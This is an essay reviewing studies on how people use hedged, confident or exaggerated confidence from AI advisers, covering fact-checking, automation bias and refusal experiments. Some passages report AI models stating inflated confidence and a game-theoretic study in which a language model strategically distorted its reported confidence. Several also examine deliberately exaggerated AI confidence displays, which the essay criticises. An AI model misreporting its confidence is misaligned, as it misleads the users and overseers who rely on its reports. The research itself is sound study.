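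| Policy | What people saw | Statements the AI decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Only that 65% of all statements were true | None | 68.9% |
| Stoplight | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | None | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure | The AI's exact probability | None | 72.3% |
| Automation without disclosure | Only that 57% of the remaining statements were true | Probability up to 39%, or 68% and above | 74.7% |
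| Automation with disclosure | The AI's exact probability | Probability below 33% or above 69% | 74.9% |

The stoplight policy sorted the AI's probabilities into three groups, divided at 40% and 68%, and showed participants each probability as its group's average. The signals amount to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", but participants saw percentages so that the wording would not affect them. They did as well with the three signals as with exact probabilities.

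The AI's uncertain predictions added little to what people could find out for themselves. When the AI had already decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its probabilities for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from letting the AI decide those cases and leaving the rest to people.

None of the policies gave people a plain "true" or "false", so the experiment did not compare hedged advice directly with decisive advice, but the researchers' model implies that plain verdicts would have done no better than probabilities. A plain "true" covers everything from a 51% chance to near certainty, so people have to treat these cases alike. Because $V(x)$ curves upwards towards both ends, people lose accuracy when the AI merges different probabilities into one signal. The model predicted 73.5% accuracy with exact probabilities,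 73.2% with three signals and 67.3% with none.

A critic of hedging could reject this prediction's assumption that people respond only to the probability an answer implies. People might follow a firm "true" even when they would have overruled an answer of 80%. The paper gives some support for this, since the policy that maximizes agreement with the AI would use just two signals, divided at about 52%. But agreeing more often doesn't make people more accurate if they also follow the AI when they know better.

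### What changes with a stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They asked Sol to assign probabilities to 5,000 of the statements, calibrated those probabilities, and used the original $V(x)$ to predict how people would respond.

| Model | AI alone | People who see the AI's probability | Best division of work | Share left to people |
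|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as used in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Having people make the final decision added 0.8 points with GPT-4o, but would subtract 3.4 with Sol. People would still do slightly better than Sol on the statements where its confidence was low, but there would be far fewer of these than with GPT-4o. On the many statements where Sol's confidence was high, people would sometimes wrongly overrule it.

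This is probably the best evidence that people lose more by falling back on their own judgement as models improve. It is a prediction, because nobody in the experiment saw Sol's answers. The estimate assumes that people would respond to an 80% from Sol as they did to an 80% from GPT-4o. Sol may also be more accurate than the table shows. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

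The 3.4-point loss comes from letting people overrule the AI. Plain verdicts would prevent it only if people nearly always followed them. If people also overruled plain verdicts, they would lose accuracy without learning which answers were doubtful.

### Self-confidence and the decision to fall back

Other experiments suggest that people are less likely to use AI advice when they are more confident in their own judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants solved visual pattern puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they adopted it 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own answer, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident.

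These participants had good reason to take the AI's advice. Only 37.0% of their first answers were right, though their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. The page stated that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answers, their accuracy rose to 49.8%. The sample was small, and the researchers caution that resisting the AI is sensible when it is wrong. Confident people rejected the AI's answers at this stage even though the answers weren't hedged.

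*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar pattern in a task closer to everyday chatbot use. Its 200 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could request advice from GPT-4. They did so for 81% of the events. Those who were more confident in their own planning asked for advice less often, and when they did ask, their plans resembled the advice less. Participants who were more confident in the AI asked more often, and their plans were closer to its advice.

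People who declined the advice wrote plans that covered 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for people who requested it. Because participants chose whether to get advice, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore ran a second study that randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. The gap shrank, with plans covering 44% of the steps without advice and 56% with it.

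People who declined advice in the first study also became more confident in themselves after finishing their plans. This could start a cycle in which people who ignore AI become steadily surer that they don't need it. The second study gives little support for that idea, because self-confidence rose more among people who received advice, and the advice didn't affect how confident they felt about a later event.

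People who worked alone wrote thinner plans, but they more often included a step missing from the AI's advice. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. In the first study, 30% of the plans written without advice included that step, compared with 15% of those written with advice.

If overconfidence makes people reject good advice, teaching them how well they perform might help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help. Participants who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained the right answers made their self-assessments more accurate. Afterwards, those who had overestimated themselves tended to use the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant.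 Those who had underestimated themselves did worse, perhaps because learning that they were better than they had thought made them feel superior to the AI.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested training that exposed an AI's weaknesses, suggests that people who underestimate the AI can also come to rely on it too little. The paper advises designers not to let users see those weaknesses first, since a bad first impression may last.

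### An AI that exaggerates its confidence

If people ignore moderately confident advice that is better than their own judgement, a designer could make the AI sound surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants chose between two possible answers when identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale, and could then adjust their response.

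The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. Across the tasks, it answered 78% to 90% of questions correctly, while people working alone answered 64% to 73% correctly. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, and the researchers told participants it was right about 80% of the time.

*"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that people kept their first answer on about half of the questions. They responded far more often to advice given with 80% to 90% confidence than to advice given with 60% to 70%. They tended to ignore the less confident advice even when it was more reliable than their own judgement.

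The researchers used this data to train a model that predicted how people would respond to any given level of confidence. They then looked for the exaggeration that would most improve people's final answers, using the rule

$$\text{displayed log-odds} = \alpha \times \text{real log-odds} + \beta$$

The log-odds are for the answer the AI prefers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants the researchers fitted. The rule never changes the answer. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, for example, 70% confidence appears as 86%, and confidence just above 50% appears as 73%.

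They tested the fitted rule on 50 new people in each task, who were randomly shown either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Stanford HAI reports that exaggeration raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The exaggeration helped because the AI was better than the participants at all four tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where its answers were most accurate. By contrast, people in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment gained by relying less on a poor AI.

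### Objections to exaggeration

Exaggeration makes people expect the AI to be right more often than it is, such as 86% of the time instead of 70%. This can do harm even if the AI correctly identifies the more likely outcome. The road manager in the weather example should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 17%. On a night with a 30% chance of ice, the AI's best guess is "no ice" with 70% confidence. If it displays 86%, the manager infers a 14% chance of ice and leaves the road unsalted. The expected loss is then $1,800, when salting would have cost $1,000.

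Exaggeration also makes wrong answers more persuasive, because the rule raises confidence in every answer. The researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confidently wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same method would probably lower their accuracy.

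Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI could mislead people. They say they don't propose the method for practical use and that they aimed to show why designers should take human behaviour into account. They also describe exaggeration as a possible nudge, since someone who sees 70% may not fully absorb what it means. Zou, a co-author, added in the Stanford HAI article that some errors are inevitable when a fallible person makes the final decision, and that even perfectly calibrated advice can't prevent them if people ignore it.

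That reply is reasonable when the alternative is good advice that nobody uses. It doesn't address the objection about honesty, because the user never agreed to see inflated numbers and can't correct for them. It also depends on people continuing to believe the numbers. People in this experiment never found out which answers were right, so they had no chance to learn that the numbers were inflated.

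Agarwal and colleagues calculated what might happen once people learned that the AI was exaggerating. In their fact-checking task, the exaggeration with the best predicted results would display 100% whenever the real probability was 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people believed these numbers, their accuracy would reach 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest probabilities. Once they worked out what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would hide useful differences between the AI's answers. This assumes that people would discount the numbers by the right amount. People who felt deceived might well discount them further.

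Exaggeration may also raise people's confidence without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that participants largely adopted the AI's level of certainty but got no better at judging when certainty was justified.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose an alternative in which the AI gives less detail but says nothing false. It sorts its probabilities into a few groups, as the stoplight policy does, with boundaries chosen to offset people's biases. In their experiment, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, a simple recommendation worked better than the full probability. But the participants knew nothing that the AI didn't also know, so they had nothing to add by overruling it. Simpler signals brought no clear gain for the fact-checkers, who could search the web and often found things that GPT-4o had missed.

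Another option is to show advice only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much a piece of information would reduce a person's errors and reveals it only when the expected benefit is large enough. On standard datasets, this worked better than always or never showing the information. In two user studies, the system's choices could lead to better decisions than letting people ask for help, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had requested it, since someone who asks for advice has probably already begun to doubt their own answer.

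## The view that people turn to a more confident source

Someone who gets a hedged answer can look elsewhere instead of falling back on their own opinion. Another chatbot, a website or a friend will probably give them a definite answer. On this view, advisers compete for attention, and those who hedge lose their audience to more confident ones. Even accurate hedges could then leave people worse advised, because those who needed a warning have gone to a source that won't give one.

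The argument depends on people leaving an adviser that hedges, but most of the evidence for it measures how much people like an answer or which adviser they would choose. These experiments don't show whether a person who has already asked one adviser will abandon it in the middle of a decision because it hedged, since people may well dislike a hedged answer and use it anyway.

### The confidence heuristic

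People often take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities.

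The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, reported that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Suppose that 70% of stocks of a certain kind rise, and that the calibrated adviser gives each one a 70% chance of rising while the overconfident adviser gives it 95%. A student who buys whatever an adviser expects to rise does equally well with either. The overconfident adviser does more damage when the student must decide how much to invest, because a 5% risk of loss might justify a much larger bet than a 30% risk.

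People may rely on confidence even when they know it has no basis. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people, chosen at random, that they had done very well on a maths test and told others that they had done badly. The two groups then scored about the same on a second test. Observers who knew that the researchers had raised or lowered people's confidence at random still bet on the confident group, and it cost them money.

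Even so, choosing the more confident source is often reasonable. If two advisers are both well calibrated, the one who says 90% is right more often than the one who says 60%, so a person who can consult only one should choose the more confident one. But this heuristic can mislead people when a source is overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated AI answers B with 70% confidence, and another source answers A without hedging, though its unhedged answers are right only 60% of the time. If the two have independent evidence and the answers were initially equally likely, the odds for B are 7/3 × 2/3, or 14 to 9, so B is still the better choice, with a 61% chance of being right. Someone who assumes the unhedged answer is 90% reliable will instead calculate 7/3 × 1/9 and end up 79% sure of A.

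### What competition does to stated confidence

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied this problem in a small market for advice. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 New Scientist article reposted on Crossing Wall Street, describes the market. Participants earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was before choosing, but not which weights the adviser had picked.

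In an example from Ariely's (2009) *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, one adviser might put 70% on the range from 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while another puts 100% on 170 to 179. The buyer sees only the percentages, "70, 15, 15" from the first adviser and "100" from the second.

The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. As the rounds went on, advisers concentrated their probabilities on fewer and fewer weights, but their advice did not become more accurate. This escalation disappeared in a version where each buyer faced a single adviser and only had to decide whether to buy. Advisers in that version were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, so competition made an existing problem worse. Competition had the same effect in a third study, where advisers differed in quality.

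In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but the appeal of confidence outweighed this tendency. Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on the buyers for "not adequately penalizing" these advisers.

Moore and Bazerman call this process a confidence arms race and point out that it eventually makes confidence useless as a signal. If competition led the AI in the worked example to drop its hedges, its answers would be just as accurate, but people could no longer tell which ones to doubt. Those who had used the hedges well would lose the 7.5 points they had gained by doing so.

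Advisers may also exaggerate their confidence when doing so doesn't benefit them. In four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found that people expressed more overconfidence when giving advice than when making private judgements, even after recipients had punished them for it. They deliberately expressed more confidence when looking competent served their interests. The comparison fits AI developers better than their models, since developers have customers to win and a model has no career to protect.

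How competition between AI providers affects users depends on what the users reward. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), a mathematical study of such competition, assumes that people choose a provider that is accurate on their own case, but warns that real competition may also push providers to exploit users' behavioural weaknesses. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result: several AIs with different faults can together serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned AI could, provided that some blend of the providers' aims comes close to what the user wants. That condition would probably fail for hedging if every provider gained by sounding sure, because they would all err towards overconfidence.

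An AI may have reason to distort its confidence even without a rival. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses a two-period game in which a person decides whether to delegate to an AI that reports its own confidence. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, so the AI can gain by departing from it. A current language model playing the game distorted its confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction. Most of the resulting loss came from information that even a sophisticated user could not recover.

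### Whether people prefer surer AI answers

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used an AI to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, and then checked how often the vote went to that answer. They report a score called strength, which amounts to

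$$\text{strength} = r \times (2a - 1)$$

where $r$ is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait and $a$ is how often the answer with more of the trait wins. A trait that makes no difference has $a = 0.5$ and scores 0.

| The answer that | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is longer | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
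| admits more limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

Voters favoured confident statements almost as much as correct ones. The size of the preference is harder to tell from the score, which also depends on how often the two answers differed in confidence. If they always differed, a strength of 0.10 would mean the more confident answer won 55% of the time. If they differed in only half of the pairs, it would have won 60% of those. A strong dislike of something rare can also produce a small score. If one answer admitted more uncertainty than the other in only a tenth of the pairs, a strength of −0.05 would mean it won a quarter of those.

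These are correlations, and some voters may have been rewarding accuracy, since models tend to sound surer when they are right. Voters also didn't have to act on the answers. The votes matter mainly because developers use human preferences to train models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% of answers right, and suggests that training may encourage this overconfidence if users prefer confident answers.

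Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people would rather have a wrong answer or none. They recruited 599 people in the United States in February 2026 and showed each person 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For every question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written both a true answer and a hallucinated one, which was plausible but false. One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinated ones. In the other groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation (for example, that it had found conflicting information).

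Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but were still more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. On average, satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for hallucinations, and about 1.9 points higher for answers of either kind than for refusals.

Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When the AI refused two questions, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When the AI refused four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, not a significant difference. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction across all 18 questions was slightly lower than in the group that saw no refusals (3.21 against 3.38).

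When the AI refused to answer some questions, participants rated its other answers about as accurate as those from an AI that never refused. They did not take the refusals as a sign that its other answers were more credible, though an AI that admits ignorance on some questions could be more careful about the rest.

The low ratings are weaker evidence for this view than they may seem. The question was how satisfied people were "with the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer to be satisfied with. Participants made no decision, so a false answer had no consequences for them. They also couldn't turn to another source. Abstention is also more extreme than hedging, because a hedged answer still gives people something to use.

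*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI sometimes abstained, people with low perceived expertise accepted the advice it did give less, while people with high perceived expertise accepted it more. The study found no evidence that abstention changed participants' confidence in their own first answers, so the first group probably wasn't rejecting advice because they felt surer of themselves. This supports the worry that a cautious AI loses influence over people who know little about the subject, who often have the most to gain from good advice. However, the experiment measured acceptance of only one AI's advice, so it doesn't show whether those people would have chosen another AI.

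### Consulting several AIs

People who can switch from one AI to another can also consult both. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who saw two AI forecasts gave weight to both, and to their own first forecast, rather than relying on only one.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested larger panels. For their experiments, they recruited 348 people through the Japanese crowdsourcing site Lancers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered once, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and then answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases.

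People who saw three AIs were more accurate than people who saw one, but seeing five did not improve accuracy further. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the researchers had trained the models on the same data, so the models' errors probably overlapped, and each extra opinion would have added less.

When the AIs agreed strongly, people followed them too readily, even when the advice was wrong. A single dissenting AI reduced this pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. If the AIs' errors were independent, three AIs in agreement would be right 93% of the time, and a two-to-one majority would be right 70% of the time. People who treat unanimous but overlapping advice as independent make the same mistake as the doctor and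 AI who both relied on one blood test.

The effect of the single dissenter is encouraging for the view that people turn to more confident sources. None of these AIs hedged, but their disagreement gave people a reason to doubt, much as a hedge would. A person who asks a second chatbot after a hedged answer might therefore become more careful if the two disagree. But if the second chatbot confidently repeats the first one's mistake, the person could end up surer of a wrong answer than if they had seen only the hedged one. The researchers varied how human the AIs sounded but did not test hedging, so the experiments can't show what people do when one adviser in a panel hedges and the others don't.

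### Unsure advisers and uncertain events

Gaertig and Simmons argue that earlier researchers had confused advisers who sound unsure of their own judgement with advisers who say confidently that the outcome is uncertain. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, often sports results. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another.

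Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* quotes some of the uncertain advice that participants judged. One adviser gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning, and another predicted that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated such advice as highly as certain advice, or higher. When they had to choose between advisers, in two of the studies, they more often picked one whose advice was uncertain. These results contradict the claim that hedging drives people to a more confident source, at least for hedges like these.

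The result seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the adviser with more extreme probabilities. One possible explanation is that people consider what a competent adviser could know. Nobody can be certain who will win a baseball game, so someone who claims to be certain looks naive. But a person's weight is a fixed fact, and an adviser who puts 100% on one range might be better at judging it. Buyers in the weight-guessing market also had little besides confidence by which to judge advisers.

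Research on how people think about advice fits this explanation fairly well. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for uncertainty. In their third experiment, Price and Stone had instead found that people with a greater need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, leaned more towards the extreme adviser. So careful thought may not always protect people from the confidence heuristic.

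If this explanation is right, an AI has less freedom to hedge than a sports forecaster. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether Lyme disease passes from person to person, have settled answers that an expert would know. An AI that says "I'm not sure, but" admits a gap in its own knowledge, in wording very close to what Gaertig and Simmons found people penalize. Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use the system in future after seeing that wording.

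Gaertig and Simmons then tested whether stated uncertainty makes people less likely to follow advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023) reports 12 studies, mostly about sport, with 17,615 participants. People first made a forecast, such as the total number of points in a football game, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half of the participants also saw a range with the guess. In one study, a model predicted 45 points, and some people also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and earned more if the one they submitted was accurate.

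The range made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's forecast. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, although several of the differences were not significant on their own. When participants could adjust their forecasts freely, the range raised the weight of advice by a similar amount. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may have used the range to check their own forecast, and switched to the adviser's forecast when their own fell outside the range.

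So a hedge in the form of a range can keep people listening to advice, but it doesn't necessarily help them choose good advice over bad. In some conditions, the researchers supplied random forecasts that were worse than the participants' own, and the effect of the range did not depend on whether the advice was good. Adding a range to a random number may therefore make it more persuasive too. The alternative to the advice in these studies was always the person's own forecast, so people never had the option of turning to a second adviser who sounded surer.

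In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest test of whether hedges damage a source's standing. They pooled 28 experiments that compared people who received information about uncertainty with people who did not. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the experiments individually showed none. The seven studies without major methodological problems also showed no overall effect.

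An average effect of zero makes it unlikely that admitting uncertainty generally ruins an adviser's reputation, but it can hide differences between wordings. Dries and colleagues found that few of the experiments had identified what makes a difference. Most used fictitious settings without real communicators. Some compared a message that expressed uncertainty with one that explicitly claimed certainty, while others compared it with one that didn't mention certainty at all. A person who trusts two sources equally may still act on the one that gives a clear instruction.

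### Confident sources caught in error

A source that always sounds sure will sometimes be confidently wrong, and it may lose its audience as a result. Tenney and colleagues showed people hypothetical testimony from eyewitnesses and then revealed that a witness had made a mistake. Errors badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but did much less harm to witnesses who had been less sure, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) recount in *Cheap talk and credibility*. People initially assumed that confidence was justified but changed their minds when they saw evidence that it wasn't.

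Sah and colleagues tested the same idea with real incentives. In their first study, 184 people estimated weights from photographs of faces. They received advice from a fictional adviser and were told that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Sounding confident helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong.

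The second study changed how easily participants could find out an adviser's past accuracy. When they could not find out, or had to pay to, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident. Sounding confident can therefore keep an inaccurate adviser from being found out, because it makes checking seem unnecessary.

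Most chatbot use is closer to the second study. Someone who asks about a side effect or a tenancy rule may never learn whether the answer was right, and checking takes effort. In the weight-guessing market, buyers noticed advisers' mistakes and still favoured confidence. The advisers that Sah and colleagues invented were wrong five times in a row, which is much easier to notice than the occasional error of a fairly good source.

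The numbers in the worked example show how the two effects might balance. Out of 100 questions, the hedging AI gives 50 hedged answers and makes 5 errors in its plain ones. If it never hedged, it would make 30 flat errors. Suppose a person abandons the AI for good with a small probability $c$ after each hedge and $e$ after each flat error, and that errors in hedged answers drive nobody away. Hedging keeps more users when

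$$50c + 5e < 30e$$

or when $c$ is less than half of $e$. If people notice one flat error in ten, and a fifth of those who notice one leave, then $e$ is 2%. Hedging would keep more users only if fewer than 1% of people left after a hedge. Where errors are easy to discover, such as in a recipe or a piece of code, $e$ might be far higher and the advantage would shift to the AI that hedges.

### Whether people leave a hedging AI

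No published experiment appears to have tested this view directly by letting people consult an AI that hedges, leave it for a more confident AI, and then make a decision with a right answer. In the market for weight guesses, buyers could choose between rival advisers, but the advisers were human, and buyers chose before they saw any advice. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction with a single AI. Gaertig and Simmons let people choose between human advisers in one set of studies and between relying on an adviser and relying on themselves in another.

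*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes close to testing this view. Participants could choose among several AI advisers or use none. They declined to use any in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft something for them, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. But the advisers differed in their decisions and reasoning, not in how much they hedged. People moved towards advisers whose recommendations matched their own values, which suggests that a rival adviser might also attract users by agreeing with them, whatever its tone.

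The best evidence on what people do mid-decision comes from Kim and colleagues. Their participants could use any source and reported searching the web more often after a first-person hedge. This is a way of turning away from the AI, but it fits the more optimistic view equally well, since people who search may find better information. Whether searching helps depends on which source they use. In the worked example, consulting the confident rival only after a hedge was better than following the AI throughout. With the stronger AI, doing the same would lower overall accuracy by ten points.

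A short experiment could also miss a slow loss of users. Suppose an AI hedges half of its answers, and 1% of the remaining users give up on it after each hedge. About 4% would have left after eight questions, the total each participant answered in the medical experiments. About 63% would have left after 200 questions, which a regular user might ask in a few months.

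## The view that people follow the answer and overlook the hedge

Some critics of hedging think it has little effect, good or bad. They argue that an answer gives people something to write down or act on, even if it begins with "I'm not sure, but". A hedge may change how honest or competent the AI seems, they think, but people still follow the answer. If so, an AI that hedged all its mistakes would mislead people nearly as often as one that never hedged. The medical experiment partly supports this view, since people who saw a hedge on a wrong answer still did worse than people who had no AI.

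### Automation bias

Much of the case rests on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking, even against contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a classic experiment in 1999, which Skitka also describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a simplified flying task, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

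Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't announce it. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people working without it missed 3% of them.

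People with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) similarly note in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, that most research on clinical decision support finds that it improves overall performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

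Participants followed the aid even though they estimated that only about 82% of its instructions were right. The true figure was 94%. Pilots have shown a similar gap between belief and action. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

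These warnings were general, like the notice under a chatbot window that it can make mistakes. Skitka's next experiment came closer to hedging individual answers. For half of its 144 participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the aid, right or wrong, so it couldn't help them tell which ones to doubt. It didn't reduce errors of either kind, and neither did telling people that they must check or giving them a partner. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

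Skitka also tested whether people dismiss contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had probably failed to check the gauges. If so, a hedge could help by getting people to check other evidence, but only if they have useful evidence to check.

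Errors of omission suggest another risk. If an AI usually hedges when it is unsure, people may take an unhedged answer as a sign that they needn't check it. The medical experiment found no evidence of this, but its eight questions may be too few for people to start depending on the hedges.

It is also unclear how far results from cockpit alarms apply to chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident language could worsen automation bias, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

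### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what happens when an AI offers an answer to people who would otherwise admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from an AI. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

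In an experiment with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. When accuracy carried no reward, the average rating was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Across the last three experiments, people in the unpaid groups got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it.

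In those three experiments, the researchers paid some participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The table shows the results of the experiment in which the researchers reminded people of these stakes before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
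|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI available, unpaid | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI available, paid for accuracy | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

Without payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by about 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people declining to answer less often, and the other 17 from people giving fewer right answers. The AI's advice therefore led some people to answer wrongly where they would have been right on their own, as well as where they would have declined to answer.

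Payment only partly reversed this. Paid participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and they got more answers right. But on these averages, a paid participant would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it, compared with nothing for someone who declined every question.

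None of the experiments tested hedged answers. Four of them used the same 18 stock answers, three for each question, and none of these expressed doubt. The results show how readily people follow decisive advice that is wrong, but not whether they would overlook a hedge. A supporter of hedging could cite them as a reason to hedge, since the harm came from decisive answers. Researchers could test the view with the same design by adding "I'm not sure, but" to the stock answers. If people overlook hedges, they should still decline only about 2% of the questions.

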